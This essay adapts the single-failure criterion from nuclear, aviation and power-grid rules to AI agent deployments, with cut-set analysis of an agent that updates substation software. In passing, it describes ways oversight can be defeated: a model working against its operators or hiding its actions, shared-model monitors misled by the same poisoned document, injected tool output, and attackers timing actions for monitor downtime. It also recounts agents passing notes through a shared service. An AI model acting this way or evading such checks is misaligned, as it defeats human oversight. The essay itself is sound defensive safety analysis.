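# A single-failure criterion for AI agent systems

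## What is a single-failure criterion, and what would it ask of an AI agent system?

A single-failure criterion is a design rule that requires a system capable of serious harm to stay safe after any one of its parts fails. The best-known version comes from nuclear regulators, and aviation and electricity grids use related rules. Companies now run AI agents, which are models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions, and some of those tools can delete data, move money or change other software. For an AI agent system, the criterion would require the deployment to still prevent a catastrophe if any one of its parts failed or began to work against it.

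### The rule as nuclear regulators wrote it

The American version dates from 1971 and appears in the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, an appendix to the federal rules for licensing reactors. It defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety functions, and adds that "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure." Suppose a pump motor seizes, the surge trips a breaker, and the breaker cuts the power to a valve. The designer has to count all of this as one failure and design the plant to withstand it.

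To comply, a fluid or electrical system must keep performing its safety functions if any one active component, such as a pump, fails while the passive components work, or if any one passive component, such as a pipe, fails while the active components work. A footnote leaves open when designers must assume that a passive component in a fluid system fails, and describes the conditions as "under development". They appear to be still under development more than fifty years later, based on CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 50*, an unofficial copy of the regulation as it stood in August 2026.

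The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the safety standards that many national regulators draw on. Its 2022 glossary defines a single failure as one that leaves a single system or component unable to perform its safety function, together with any failures that result from it. The single-failure criterion requires a system to keep doing its job despite any single failure.

The American definition starts from an occurrence, and a fire that burns two neighbouring pumps is one occurrence. The IAEA's definition starts from the failure of one component and adds only the failures that result from it, so it would not include the second pump, which failed because of the fire. Read literally, only the American rule covers shared causes. In practice, the Atomic Energy Commission did not go quite that far. It listed "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among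 the matters for which it had no specific requirements yet, and it was still considering whether to write criteria against industrial sabotage. It is clearer to define a single failure as the failure of one component together with every further failure it causes, and a common-cause failure as the failure of several components from one shared cause.

The IAEA's design requirements apply the single-failure criterion to each "safety group". *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a report for Canada's nuclear regulator, distinguishes a safety group from a safety system. A safety system does one job, such as removing heat from the core, while a safety group includes all the systems that must act together in a given accident, such as the break of a large pipe. The distinction matters because a plant with two working pumps can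 still lose both if the only sensor that starts them fails. For AI agents, the natural equivalent of a safety group is all the components that together deliver one safety function, such as blocking an unauthorised irreversible action. A safety function is something the deployment must always be able to do or prevent.

Two further details make the rule stricter than it sounds. The IAEA requirement counts spurious action as a failure, so a valve that opens when it should stay closed has failed, just like one that sticks. According to Basic and Vrbanic, the analysis must usually also assume that undetectable failures are already present, including those in untested parts. A backup may be broken without anyone noticing until it is needed, which engineers call a latent failure.

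### Redundancy, diversity and depth

Designers usually comply through redundancy, meaning that more than one component can perform the same function. American plants must draw grid power over two physically independent circuits, so that one remains if the other is lost. The number of spares needed depends on what else may be out of service. Bašić and Vrbanić (2016), in *International Context Regarding Application Of Single Failure Criterion (SCF) For New Reactors*, report that some countries require certain functions to survive a failure while another component is in repair. Such a plant needs three pumps if one can carry the whole load, or four if each carries half, because one pump may be in repair when another fails.

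This arithmetic assumes that the spares do not fail together. A flood that disables both pumps in one room is a common-cause failure, and adding more pumps to that room would not help. Bašić and Vrbanić, summarising older IAEA guidance, note that identical components can satisfy the single-failure criterion even though a common cause would nullify their redundancy. The rules also allow some sharing. For example, the American requirement for two grid circuits allows both to pass through the same switchyard.

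Engineers usually address this with diversity, which means using redundant components that differ in design, so that one cause is less likely to make them all fail. An American water-cooled reactor, for example, must have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different design principles, one of which must use control rods.

Redundant components do the same job in parallel, whereas defence in depth uses successive safeguards, so that harm requires all of them to fail. For example, radioactive material that escapes from a reactor's cooling circuit still has to get through a nearly leak-tight containment building. According to a principle quoted in the IAEA glossary, when designers implement defence in depth properly, "no single technical, human or organizational failure could lead to harmful effects". This is probably the closest wording in the nuclear rules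 to what one would want for AI agents, because it covers people and organisations as well as equipment. It holds only if each level is effective independently of the others.

### How an instruction becomes an action

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) include in a deployed AI system not only the model but also its data, software, tools, memory, human overseers and interactions with other systems. An agent deployment is therefore one or more models acting through tools, together with the software, data, monitors and people around them.

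Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up disk space on a server. A program wrapped around the model combines the request with standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and any documents it has fetched, and passes the text to the model. The model replies with text that includes the name of a tool and the settings to run it with, perhaps a command to delete a folder. Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet. The wrapper program checks the command against the agent's permissions. Depending on the set-up, it may also hold the command until somebody approves it, or send it to a monitor, which is a model, program or person that checks an agent's actions and can flag or stop them. The tool then runs the command with whatever access rights the operators gave it and deletes the folder. The result goes back to the model as text, and the loop starts again.

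Real deployments add many safeguards to this loop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public material to reconstruct how a leading AI developer might run a coding agent internally. The scenario includes human approval for most commands outside a pre-approved list, restricted computing environments for at least some agents, and automated monitoring that feeds a human audit. The auditors look closely at only a minority of cases.

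### The question applied to a deployment

Suppose the server in the example holds a company's customer records, and the safety function is that no agent may permanently destroy them without authorisation. There are two safeguards: a monitor that reads each command, and an engineer who approves deletions. If the monitor fails, the safety function survives as long as the engineer sees every deletion. But if the engineer sees only the commands that the monitor flags, the approval step fails too, and the two losses count as one failure. Both safeguards also fail if the wrapper program can no longer hold a command back, because both depend on it. The deployment therefore has only one layer of protection, although it seemed to have two. A backup copy of the records, stored where the agent has no access, would add an independent second layer.

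A component that simply stops working is the milder case. A component that an attacker controls, or a model that itself works against its operators, may keep running and take the most harmful action available to it. The nuclear rules partly cover this case. They count spurious action as failure, and Western European regulators, in the reference levels that Bašić and Vrbanić reproduce, require designers to assume the worst single failure at the most unfavourable time and in the most unfavourable configuration. To apply that requirement, the analyst has to think somewhat like an adversary. But an AI agent might also hide what it is doing or persuade an operator to cause a second failure, which a valve that opens by accident cannot do.

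### An answer without failure rates

This test is attractive for AI mainly because an analyst can run it without knowing how often anything fails. In the nuclear setting, the IAEA describes deterministic analysis as studying types of accident without considering the probabilities of different event sequences. The alternative is to break the path to a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine them.

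Carlucci and colleagues considered a probabilistic approach to loss of control, which they define as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. They concluded that every stage of the approach fails. There is no established way to divide such an event into steps that can be quantified, the historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero, and tests of whether models are inclined to misbehave are too immature to supply the missing numbers. Pan and colleagues add that operators rarely record exposure, such as how many tasks or tool calls an agent has carried out, so nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. The problem extends beyond AI. The IAEA glossary notes that there is no generally recognised way to quantify the reliability of software.

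The test also directs attention to the whole deployment. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects that safety benchmarks usually score an agent alone, by its accuracy on separate tasks, and so treat it as a single point of failure. Using one laboratory-safety benchmark as a case, Radpour argues that an imperfect AI system can still make a laboratory safer if it catches the mistakes that tired or inattentive people make. Safety then depends on how the people and the AI system perform together, and above all on whether they make different mistakes.

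A single-failure criterion still requires some qualitative judgements about probability. The IAEA, for example, allows designers to leave out the failure of a passive component if they can justify with high confidence that it is very unlikely. A rule for AI agents would need a similar line between credible failures, which the design must withstand, and those too remote to consider. Because the test is yes-or-no, it would also need a standard for each safeguard. Otherwise, a monitor that catches half of all harmful commands would count the same as one that catches nearly all of them.

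### Components, failures and independence

To apply the rule to agents, one has to settle three questions that have no obvious answers: what counts as a component, what counts as a failure, and whether failures are independent.

A pump is easy to identify as one part, but the parts of an AI agent system are harder to define. Ten agents that run on the same model might count as ten components or one, so losing "any one part" could mean losing a tenth of the system or all of it. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) gives one way to divide a system, using seven layers: physical equipment, sensing, data, computing and decision logic, execution, the outside environment, and timing. These layers are useful because they can describe both a warehouse robot and a banking assistant, but they are coarse. In one of the paper's applications, the computing layer includes both the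 software that plans the agent's work and the logic of its applications and tools. Removing that whole layer is a much harsher test than removing only the planner. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that drawing system boundaries takes judgement, and that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw them differently.

Failure is also hard to define. Under the IAEA's definition, a component fails when it can no longer function within its acceptance criteria, which for a pump might be a flow rate and a pressure. Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure as the first challenge for AI reliability. Their own broad definition includes unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as well as wrong results. A correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning also counts as a failure, but an agent that recognises it is stuck and hands over to a person has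 succeeded. This seems a sensible standard for everyday reliability, but it is probably too broad for a criterion about catastrophe, because the many minor failures would obscure the ones that matter.

Whatever the definition, the analyst must also trace what each failure sets off. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* represents a failure path as a sequence $\pi = [(\ell_1, m_1), (\ell_2, m_2), \dots, (\ell_n, m_n)]$. Each $\ell_i$ is a layer, each $m_i$ is a way for that layer to fail, such as delay or omission, and the system's connections must allow each step. In this notation, a single failure is a first pair $(\ell_1, m_1)$ together with everything it sets off along such paths.

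Independence may be the hardest requirement to meet. The monitor that watches an AI agent may be another copy of the same model, and a document that misleads one copy can mislead the other. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives the wrong probability that both fail. Two safeguards that each miss one harmful command in a hundred would together miss one in ten thousand if their misses were independent, but one in a hundred if they missed exactly the same commands. Most real cases will fall somewhere between, with correlated failures, which occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Removing one component at a time does not reveal this problem. When either copy of the model is removed, the other is still there, so the deployment passes,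 just as two identical pumps would pass even if a flood in their room could disable both.

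## What has the criterion achieved and missed in nuclear power, aviation and power grids?

Reactor designers, aircraft makers and grid operators have worked under some version of the criterion for decades, and it has removed many weak points from their systems. Several well-documented accidents and blackouts still happened, usually because several failures shared a cause or because analysts had made a wrong assumption before they began analyzing the loss of individual components.

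### How a reactor designer runs the analysis

The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and identifies the safety group, which is the equipment that has to respond to it. The analyst then assumes that one component in the group fails, adds every failure that follows from it, and checks whether the remaining equipment can still keep the reactor within its limits. Canadian rules for small reactors, which Bašić and Vrbanić describe, require this analysis for every element of every safety group, in the worst configuration that the plant's operating rules permit. For example, if the operating rules allow one pump to be under repair, the analyst has to assume that it is.

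The analyst has to assume the worst failure, including spurious action, at the worst moment, and also make cautious assumptions about the state of the plant. It isn't always obvious which assumption is cautious. It is cautious to assume high pressure inside the containment building when checking whether the building will hold, but low pressure when checking how quickly water can refill the reactor core.

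A passive component can be exempt only if the designer shows that it has a low failure rate and that the initiating event would not affect its function. For example, a sturdy water tank might qualify, but not if the accident under study could damage it.

While one of two pumps is being repaired, the plant does not really meet the criterion, because neither pump could do the job if the other failed. Older IAEA guidance, which Bašić and Vrbanić summarise, allows this only for a relatively short time. The operating rules set a limit, known as an allowed outage time. If the crew cannot restore or replace the pump within that limit, they must shut the plant down or put it in some other safe state. Longer repairs are acceptable if the remaining equipment could still withstand a single failure, or if another system can take over.

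A rough calculation shows how much protection the criterion gives. By a rule of thumb that Bašić and Vrbanić cite, a train (a pump with its valves and supplies) fails about once in 100 demands if an electric motor drives the pump, and about once in 10 if a steam turbine does. Suppose an accident happens once in 10,000 years of operation. The accident and the failure of one electric train then coincide about once in a million years, and the criterion requires the design to withstand that combination. A second electric train would fail at the same time only about once in 100 million years, if the two trains fail independently.

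### What reactor regulators found after three decades

In *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2005), an expert group that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credited the criterion with "generally" producing robust designs. It explained that designers who search for the most damaging single failure end up studying their design's weaknesses systematically. On this view, much of the benefit comes from the search as well as from spare equipment such as pumps.

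The committee also concluded that the criterion had not always made safety systems reliable enough. Redundancy alone may not protect against common-cause failures, several independent failures at once, or several human errors. It may also not help when redundant components are close together or share a support system, such as a power supply or source of cooling water.

The NRC had already added separate rules for some of these cases. One covers station blackouts, in which a plant loses both its grid connection and its emergency generators. Another covers events in which the reactor should shut down automatically but does not. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC also required certain plants to make the backup water supply to their steam generators more reliable. Each rule addresses a combination of failures that could still threaten a plant that met the single-failure criterion.

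The criterion was also a poor guide to where spare components matter most, because it requires them everywhere. NRC staff used computer models of plant risk to estimate how redundancy in different systems affected the frequency of core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. The effect varied by a factor of about a hundred. Reducing redundancy made core damage much more frequent in some cases and made almost no difference in others.

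The staff had proposed several alternatives. One would use estimated frequencies to choose which failures a designer must assume. Another would relax the redundancy requirements for equipment that matters little to safety. The most ambitious would set a reliability target for each safety function and require more redundancy and diversity for more frequent events. The committee agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose, and the NRC made the work part of a broader plan for new reactor rules, which it described in *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006).

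### The move towards probabilities

That plan took twenty years to produce a final rule, Part 53, which the NRC issued in March 2026 as an optional licensing route for new reactors. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, applicants on this route must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or both. The older route relies on standard design rules such as the single-failure assumption. Part 53 still requires defence in depth.

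The NRC has since proposed changes to the older route too. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria, which contain the single-failure rule, without requesting a formal exemption. The accompanying draft guidance sets numerical thresholds for which events count as credible. Designers would use traditional cautious methods for initiating events that occur at least once in 10,000 reactor-years, and more realistic assumptions for less frequent events, down to once in a million reactor-years. They could generally leave out anything rarer.

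Supporters of this shift argue that a risk assessment already accounts for the probability that each component fails, so requiring it to assume one extra failure only distorts the result. According to Bašić and Vrbanić, a committee of the American Nuclear Society made this argument in 2010 and recommended keeping the criterion as a tool for improving designs but not as a requirement. The argument is strong if the failure rates are reliable, but if they are mostly guesses, the criterion at least guarantees that somebody has looked at what happens when each component fails.

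The same advisory committee broadly supported the 2026 proposal. However, its letter on the *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) cautioned that the existing rules on blackouts and failed shutdowns were developed from experience with large water-cooled reactors. Reactors with new coolants and little operating history may have different weaknesses, so meeting those rules would not automatically give them adequate defence in depth.

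### Aviation's stricter version

American rules for large airliners require that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and also that it "not result from a single failure". Both requirements are in 14 CFR 25.1309, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Because both apply, a manufacturer cannot use a part's reliability to justify leaving out a backup, or use the backup to justify ignoring the probability limit.

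*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the rule, interprets "extremely improbable" as roughly once in a billion flight hours or less. It counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of each other. If two computers might share a design error, their failures therefore count as one, whereas the IAEA's definition would treat the computers as two components. The guidance lists many possible shared causes, including a localised fire, a maintenance mistake and a sensor that supplies several systems.

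The criterion has a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree would not happen. The manufacturer may not use probabilities to make that case. This test is arguably sounder than a numerical threshold, because a poor model can produce a very small probability.

How strict the rule is depends on how bad the manufacturer expects the outcome to be. The FAA's main classes are as follows.

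| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, roughly | Ban on single failures under 25.1309? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | No |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Yes |

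### One hidden failure plus one more

Before 2024, the American rule did not stop the FAA from certifying an aircraft in which one undetected failure could combine with a second to cause a disaster. Such an aircraft technically meets the single-failure ban. But after the hidden failure occurs, it may fly for months without anyone on board knowing that one more failure could cause an accident.

The amendment requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to keep them as brief as possible. If just two failures could cause a catastrophe, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also meet three conditions. First, it must show that further fault tolerance is impractical. Second, with one latent failure present, the chance of the catastrophe must be remote, meaning about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. Third,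 the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with a given active failure must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

These limits work together with the overall target of one in a billion. Let $p$ be the probability that the hidden failure is present and $r$ the hourly rate of the failure that would complete the accident. In a simple case the manufacturer needs

$$p \times r \leq 10^{-9}.$$

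If $p$ is at its limit of $10^{-3}$, $r$ can be at most $10^{-6}$. If $r$ is $10^{-5}$, $p$ can be at most $10^{-4}$.

The manufacturer can reduce $p$ by making the part more reliable or by checking it more often. Under the guidance, the manufacturer can measure exposure by multiplying the failure rate by the time between checks. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours to stay within 1 in 1,000. The FAA prefers automatic checks, such as a self-test when the system powers up, to scheduled maintenance at long intervals.

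### How one sensor brought down two airliners

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service with a dangerous single point of failure despite the ban. Its MCAS software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the wing seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. Two sensors measured this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. False readings activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

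Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the first crash that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed the function to depend on one sensor. Boeing also did not have to do the more detailed failure analysis that a higher class would have required.

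The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the nose dropping and correct it within a few seconds, using controls they already knew. In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to diagnose the problem during these warnings, and MCAS could push the nose down again after they had corrected it.

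Boeing also had some contrary evidence. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. An alert meant to tell crews that the two sensors disagreed also did not work on most of the fleet, including the Lion Air aircraft. This latent failure deprived the crew of information that might have helped them understand what was happening.

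Boeing's analysis treated the pilots as a second layer of protection, although the sensor failure that activated MCAS also made their job harder. Under the criterion, the analysis should have included the pilots' confusion as a consequence of the sensor failure. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event.

In its current guidance, the FAA partly addresses this problem by advising manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and not to use crew action as a substitute for good design. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is reasonable, the analysis may assume the crew acts correctly. Much therefore still depends on whether anyone has tested those two conditions realistically.

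### Power grids and the N-1 rule

Grid operators call their version N-1. A grid with N elements in service must be able to lose any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without overloading the others or pushing voltages outside their limits. Control rooms check this repeatedly during the day, using a model of the grid's current state. After an element is lost, operators must rearrange the grid until it could survive another loss. Australia's National Electricity Rules call for this as soon as practical and within 30 minutes.

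Rules differ from place to place on which losses to count. Under the European Union's 2017 guideline on operating transmission systems, the loss of a single element is an ordinary contingency. The simultaneous loss of several elements from a common cause, such as the loss of two circuits that hang from the same towers, is an exceptional contingency. Operators must include some exceptional contingencies in their checks, depending on factors such as location, design and weather. Several simultaneous losses without a common cause are classed as out of range, and operators need not prepare for them in the same way.

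Australia uses a broader test, under which a contingency is credible if the Australian Energy Market Operator considers it reasonably possible in the circumstances. Losing one generator or one major piece of transmission equipment normally qualifies, but losing both circuits on the same towers normally does not. The operator can reclassify an event when conditions change. If a bushfire or lightning storm approaches the towers, for example, the operator may treat the loss of both circuits as credible for a few hours and run the grid more cautiously.

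This flexibility did not prevent a blackout across the whole of South Australia in September 2016. Tornadoes damaged several transmission lines, and the faults caused a series of voltage dips. The operator's 2017 report found that nine wind farms then cut their output because a protective setting, unknown to the operator, limited how many dips their turbines would ride through in a short time. The shortfall overloaded the main link to neighbouring Victoria, the link disconnected, and the South Australian grid collapsed. The operator had not reclassified the loss of several lines as credible that day. Even if it had, its model would have lacked the setting that made the wind farms fail together.

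### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power almost completely within a few minutes. That October, an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report describing a cascade driven by excessive voltage. Generators in southern and western Spain began to disconnect, and the grid lost more than 2 gigawatts of generation in about 20 seconds. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, which caused more generators to disconnect.

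The Spanish government's report of June 2025 attributed the collapse to a combination of causes. The grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day, partly because a conventional power station due to run in the south was unavailable and the grid operator had not replaced it. Several plants did not hold voltage down as much as the rules required. Some generators also disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to.

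Neither report traces the blackout to the loss of one line or power station that the rest of the grid could not replace. The initial loss was smaller than the 3 gigawatts for which continental Europe holds emergency reserves. Compliance with N-1 offers limited reassurance here because an N-1 study removes one element and usually assumes that the others behave as the rules require. In Spain, many were already falling short of those rules, and they responded to the same rise in voltage in the same harmful way.

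### What carries over to AI agents

Aviation's definition of a single failure seems the most useful to borrow. Under it, an analyst would treat the failures of an agent and its monitor as a single failure unless someone could show that the two fail independently. That avoids a long argument about whether two copies of a model are separate components, and it gives a company a reason to produce evidence of independence if it wants credit for a second safeguard. Nuclear regulators have a similar concern about redundant equipment that runs identical software.

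The 737 MAX case shows the danger of classifying a function as harmless because a person is expected to step in. For an agent that can delete customer records, the analyst should first ask how bad the outcome would be if the human approver did not intervene. The analyst should then count the approver as a safeguard only as far as tests that reproduce the whole failure support it. If a faulty log would mislead both the agent and the approver, a test that shows the approver an accurate log is weak evidence that the approver would catch the error.

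The rules on outages and latent failures also have counterparts for AI agents. A company could limit how long agents may keep working while a monitor is down, and it could check regularly that the monitor still catches harmful commands. Australia's practice of reclassifying events suggests that the list of credible failures can change. If a company learned that attackers had found a way to manipulate a particular model, it might immediately reclassify the simultaneous failure of every agent using that model as credible.

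Failure-rate estimates transfer much less well to AI agents. Reactor analysts can draw on decades of records from pumps and valves, and aircraft makers can compare a new part with similar parts that have flown for years. Even so, the FAA warns that component failure rates are typically not precise enough for accurate estimates. A company may replace an AI model within months, and the model's failure rate can change with the task, the instructions and the documents it reads. A target of one failure in a billion hours would have little meaning for such a system. This strengthens the case for a test that doesn't require failure rates, even as nuclear regulators move away from that kind of test.

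Engineers in these industries can also usually calculate what a failure will cause, because the laws that govern currents and coolant flows are well understood. Their models can omit something important, as in South Australia, but operators can correct them afterwards. There is no comparable model of how an agent will react when a tool returns a false result.

Deliberate harm is another important difference. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that a manufacturer must consider, but an attacker who controls an AI agent might wait until a monitor is down, or imitate the kind of command that approvers usually approve with little scrutiny.

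One advantage of AI agents is that stopping them is often safe. An airliner has to keep flying until it can land, and a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. A coding agent can usually stop safely unless it is halfway through changing a live database or running something that other people depend on.

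## What are the components of an AI agent deployment, and where does one end?

Someone has to list the components before an analyst can remove them one at a time. The list largely determines the result, because an omitted part never fails in the analysis, and two parts listed as one cannot count as backups for each other.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and digital technology regulator IMDA, is a reasonable starting point. It lists the model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools, communication protocols, controls, and logging and monitoring. IMDA added the controls and logging only in May 2026, although a single-failure analysis has to examine them most closely. The list leaves out some parts that matter here, such as the machines everything runs on and the channel that delivers updates.

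### What each component can do to safety

The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and suppliers release them in versions. Every agent and monitor on the same version has the same weaknesses, and all of them may behave differently after the supplier replaces that version. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any such change, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. The same applies to the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. A careless edit can remove a restriction from every agent that uses the prompt.

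A bug in the orchestration software, the program around the model, can cause it to skip a check. Pan and colleagues warn that an agent that assigns work to the others can become a single point of failure. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends splitting the orchestration software into parts with narrow jobs. A planner may generate a bad command, but a separate router can refuse it if it is malformed or against policy, and an execution gateway can test it in a simulation before running it.

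A tool server is the program that makes tools available to an agent. A tool can do damage directly if it has more power than the task requires. It can also mislead the model, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies. Tools can send instructions back to the model, and agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

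Retrieved documents can mislead a model in the same way. Memory, the notes an agent keeps between tasks, carries an extra risk because one false entry may influence the agent's work long after the original source is gone.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let software act on other systems. Attackers can steal them more easily when companies store them badly, share them among agents or never change them. An attacker with an agent's key can bypass the limits on the agent's behaviour, and the logs will record the attacker's actions as the agent's.

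Monitors and human approvers can miss a harmful action, or never see it. The combiner, which turns their verdicts into one decision, can make all of these checks ineffective at once. For example, if it treats a missing verdict as approval, it lets every action through when the monitors crash. Permission checks can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that check permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker exploit an approval that should have expired.

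An update channel can change an agent and its monitor at the same time, and whoever controls a host machine can usually alter everything on it. Shared services are easy to overlook. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which agents that were supposed to work separately left each other notes in a shared service for installing software packages.

Finally, a stop mechanism halts an agent and a rollback mechanism restores an earlier state. Operators rarely use either, so both are prone to latent failures. A stop button that sends its signal through the orchestration software will also fail whenever that software does.

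### An agent that updates an electricity operator's software

Suppose a regional electricity operator uses an agent to propose and install software changes on the computers that control its substations. A vendor publishes a fix, and an engineer asks the agent to apply it. The planning model reads the vendor's notice and the operator's procedures, which a tool server fetches from a document store. The model then writes a package containing the vendor's files, the new settings, a list of target machines and a summary.

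The package then goes through three checks. The reviewer, a second copy of the planning model, reads the package and the same documents. The permission check, an ordinary program with fixed rules, confirms that the vendor has signed the files, the machines are on an approved list and the timing is allowed. A human approver reads the summary. The installation gateway, which is also the combiner, should install a package only if all three checks have approved that exact package. If a machine then behaves abnormally, the rollback system restores its previous software.

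The safety function is to prevent any harmful change from staying on the control computers long enough to cut off customers. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar scenario without these safeguards. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

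The table shows what each component in the operator's deployment depends on. Components with the same entry in a column share a possible cause of failure.

| Component | Model version | Data source | Credentials | Host | Staff in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Version A | Document store | None | Supplier's cloud | AI team |
| Reviewer | Version A | Document store | None | Supplier's cloud | AI team |
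| Tool server | None | Document store | Service account | Server 1 | AI team |
| Document store | None | Vendors' notices, staff notes | Service account | Server 1 | AI team |
| Credentials (key to the service account) | None | None | Service account | Servers 1 and 2 | Operations team |
| Permission check | None | Its own rule list | None | Server 2 | Operations team |
| Human approver | None | Planning model's summary | Personal login | Own workstation | Operations team |
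| Installation gateway | None | Package and approvals | Service account | Server 2 | Operations team |
| Rollback system | None | Saved software versions | Service account | Server 2 | Operations team |

### Finding the single points of failure

Engineers search for single points of failure by working backwards from the harm. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) describes a cut set as a combination of failures that causes the harm. A cut set is minimal if leaving out any one failure would prevent the harm. A deployment meets the single-failure criterion when no minimal cut set contains only one failure, provided the analyst has also traced what each failure sets off. Some work on AI agents uses the term in the opposite sense. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a cut set is a set of conditions whose removal blocks the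 harm.

For the electricity operator, let $P$ mean that the planning model proposes a harmful change. Let $R$, $C$ and $A$ mean that the reviewer, the permission check and the approver let it through. $G$ means that the gateway installs it without the approvals, and $B$ means that the rollback system does not restore the old software in time. If each component can fail only at its own job, the harm $H$ occurs when

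$$H = P \wedge B \wedge \big(G \vee (R \wedge C \wedge A)\big),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The minimal cut sets are $\{P, G, B\}$ and $\{P, R, C, A, B\}$. At least three components have to fail, so the deployment seems to pass comfortably.

It fails, however, because the tool server, the document store, the gateway and the rollback system all use one service account. Anyone who obtains its key can write directly to the control computers and delete the saved versions, without involving either model or any of the three checks. The key is therefore a cut set of size one, and so is any program that stores it, if an attacker takes that program over. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends looking for capabilities that have no backup. That is a sensible first step, but it could miss this problem, because the reviewer, the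 approver and the rollback system all look like backups.

The operator could give the gateway and the rollback system separate accounts, and let the tool server only read documents and submit packages. But the rollback system would still need to write to the control computers to restore old software, so an attacker who controlled it could install something harmful, with no second rollback system to reverse it. To prevent this, the control computers could refuse anything from the rollback system except versions they had already run safely. The gateway and the rollback system also share a server and a team, so until the operator separates those too, one intruder on Server 2 or one malicious administrator could defeat both.

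The longer cut set also offers less protection than its length suggests. A false vendor notice in the document store could lead the planning model to propose a dangerous setting, the reviewer to accept it and the approver to read a reassuring summary. The permission check might work correctly and still allow the change, because a bad setting on an approved machine breaks none of its rules. Only the rollback system would then protect customers. If the change could cut them off within seconds, before a rollback was possible, the document store would be another cut set of size one.

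The method depends on the analyst thinking of these connections. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that agent failures often arise from how the planner, memory, tools and users interact, so an analysis that starts from separate components can miss some.

### How a company could choose convenient boundaries

A smaller deployment might have only the planning model and the reviewer. If each copy of the model counts as a component, the only minimal cut set contains both copies, and the deployment passes. With ten reviewers, eleven copies would have to fail. A company could formally meet the requirement by paying for more copies, even if they all miss the same harmful changes.

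Treating all the AI as one component creates the opposite problem. Fixed rules can rarely judge whether a complicated software change is sound, and people cannot read every change if agents produce thousands a day. Every safeguard that can judge a change's content then uses AI, so removing "the AI" removes them all. The company could not meet the requirement even with well-designed monitors, and would get no credit for improving them. That might be acceptable for the most dangerous actions, but it would effectively ban agents from taking them.

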